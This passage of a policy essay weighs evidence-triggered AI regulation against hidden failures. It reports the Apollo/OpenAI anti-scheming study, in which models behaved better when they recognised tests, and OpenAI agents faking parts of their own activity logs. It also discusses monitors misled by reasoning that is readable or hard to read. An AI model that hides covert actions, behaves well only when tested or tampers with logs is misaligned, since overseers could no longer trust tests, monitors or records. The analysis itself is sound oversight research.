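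Someone has to look for slow, hidden failures to find them. Gomez and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in 1,000. The term means roughly the risk that relying on the chatbot distorts a user's beliefs or decisions. The share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. No user would report this as an incident, because nothing identifiable happens on any particular day. Anthropic saw the change because it measured the same thing twice. Other developers measure overlapping but different things, so nobody can combine the results, which is why Gomez and colleagues want standard categories.

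An independent investigator could also look for such patterns. ExecutiveGov reports that in September Senator Ed Markey proposed a five-member federal board that would investigate major cyber incidents and emerging risks from AI but could not make rules. Its role would resemble the NTSB's in aviation.

If a failure is both fast and hidden, most of the damage happens before there is any evidence of it. Reports, lawsuits and new laws can then only help prevent the next failure. A trigger still helps if it depends on what a model can do rather than on what it has done. But such a trigger is also precautionary, so supporters of evidence-triggered regulation have to accept either some precaution or the risk of such failures.

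### When tests stop showing the problem

An AI model can hide a failure in a way that a drug or a bank cannot, by behaving differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions such as withholding or distorting important information. Across a wide range of tests, training cut the rate of covert action from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

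But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers then varied how aware the models were of this, and found that greater awareness made covert action rarer. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use, and the researchers could not say how much.

If models behave best when tested, a trigger based on bad conduct in a test will go off too rarely. A trigger based on ability is more robust because a model has to do the task to get the score, although it could still do badly on purpose.

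Apollo and OpenAI could study awareness because the models wrote out their reasoning in readable text. This evidence may be getting worse. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Readable reasoning can also mislead, as it did Anthropic's monitoring tool in the Mythos 5 case.

NIST's workshop made records of agents' reasoning a technical priority because conventional security tools may not detect an agent's unauthorised actions. These records will be less useful if the reasoning becomes less informative. Logs of an agent's actions, such as the commands it ran and the servers it contacted, don't have this weakness. But they have to be kept where the agent can't tamper with them, since OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026)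 accordingly tells developers to check and secure the monitors as well as the models.

In the worked example about deploying first, monitoring had to catch 64% of harmful technologies to beat perfect laboratory tests. That example assumed that a regulator could get good evidence from either laboratory tests or monitoring. But laboratory tests are less reliable when models recognise them, and monitoring in use is less reliable when models' reasoning is hard to read. If both become less reliable, hidden failure makes both waiting and deploying worse, without clearly favouring either.

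### The argument from warning signs

Optimists such as Narayanan and Kapoor have a reply, which goes roughly like this:

1. Large failures usually follow smaller failures of the same kind.
2. Somebody notices the smaller failures.
3. Developers or governments then repair the cause.
4. AI spreads slowly enough through the economy that the repair comes before the large failure.

The events of 2026 support the first premise fairly well, because OpenAI and Anthropic both had failures before the breaches they disclosed in July. The events support the second premise less well, because OpenAI's staff did not escalate the company's earlier failures and Anthropic did not notice its own until August.

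Hindsight also makes the first premise look stronger than it is. After a disaster, investigators can nearly always find something that looks like a warning, but before the disaster, engineers see it among many other oddities that lead to nothing.

A simple model shows how much depends on noticing. Suppose there are *r* small failures for every large one, and each small failure has a chance *d* of leading to an effective repair. If failures happen independently and at steady rates, then

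> chance that the large failure comes before any effective warning = 1 ÷ (1 + r × d)

If there are 100 small failures for every large one, the chance that a large failure comes before the first repair is about 1% if every small failure leads to a repair, 9% if one in ten does, and 50% if only one in a hundred does. A model that behaves well whenever someone is watching reduces the share of small failures that lead to a repair (*d*) without making a large failure less likely.

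The remedy also takes time. If the large failure happens once every ten years on average, a 23-month lag after an effective warning leaves a 17% chance that it happens before the remedy is in place. A three-month lag leaves about 2.5%. These numbers are invented, and assuming a steady rate may be too optimistic if models become more capable during the lag.

The fourth premise covers only some failures. Slow adoption does not protect against misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept, or against failures during development, such as the Hugging Face breach. The premise is much more convincing for harms that arise as organisations hand over decisions to AI, since they usually do so gradually.

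Several kinds of evidence would count against the optimists:

- A serious failure occurs, and investigators with full access to the records find no earlier failure of the same kind.
- Independent audits find that models behave much worse in ordinary use than in tests, and that nobody had noticed.
- The same failure keeps happening after developers have identified its cause and reported a repair.
- A new ability causes serious harm across many organisations in less time than a regulator needs to respond.

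Any test of the argument has to use medium-sized failures, because a catastrophe would settle the question too late to be useful. Optimists could state beforehand how large a failure without warning would have to be to change their minds. After each serious incident, investigators should then search for earlier signs, including any that employees saw and dismissed, and publish the result even if they find none.

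Recursive self-improvement would be the hardest test of the fourth premise. Amodei's proposals of 30 November include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Ninety days is about as long as federal agencies took to write voluntary guidance after the Hugging Face breach, and about an eighth of the time California took to pass a law.
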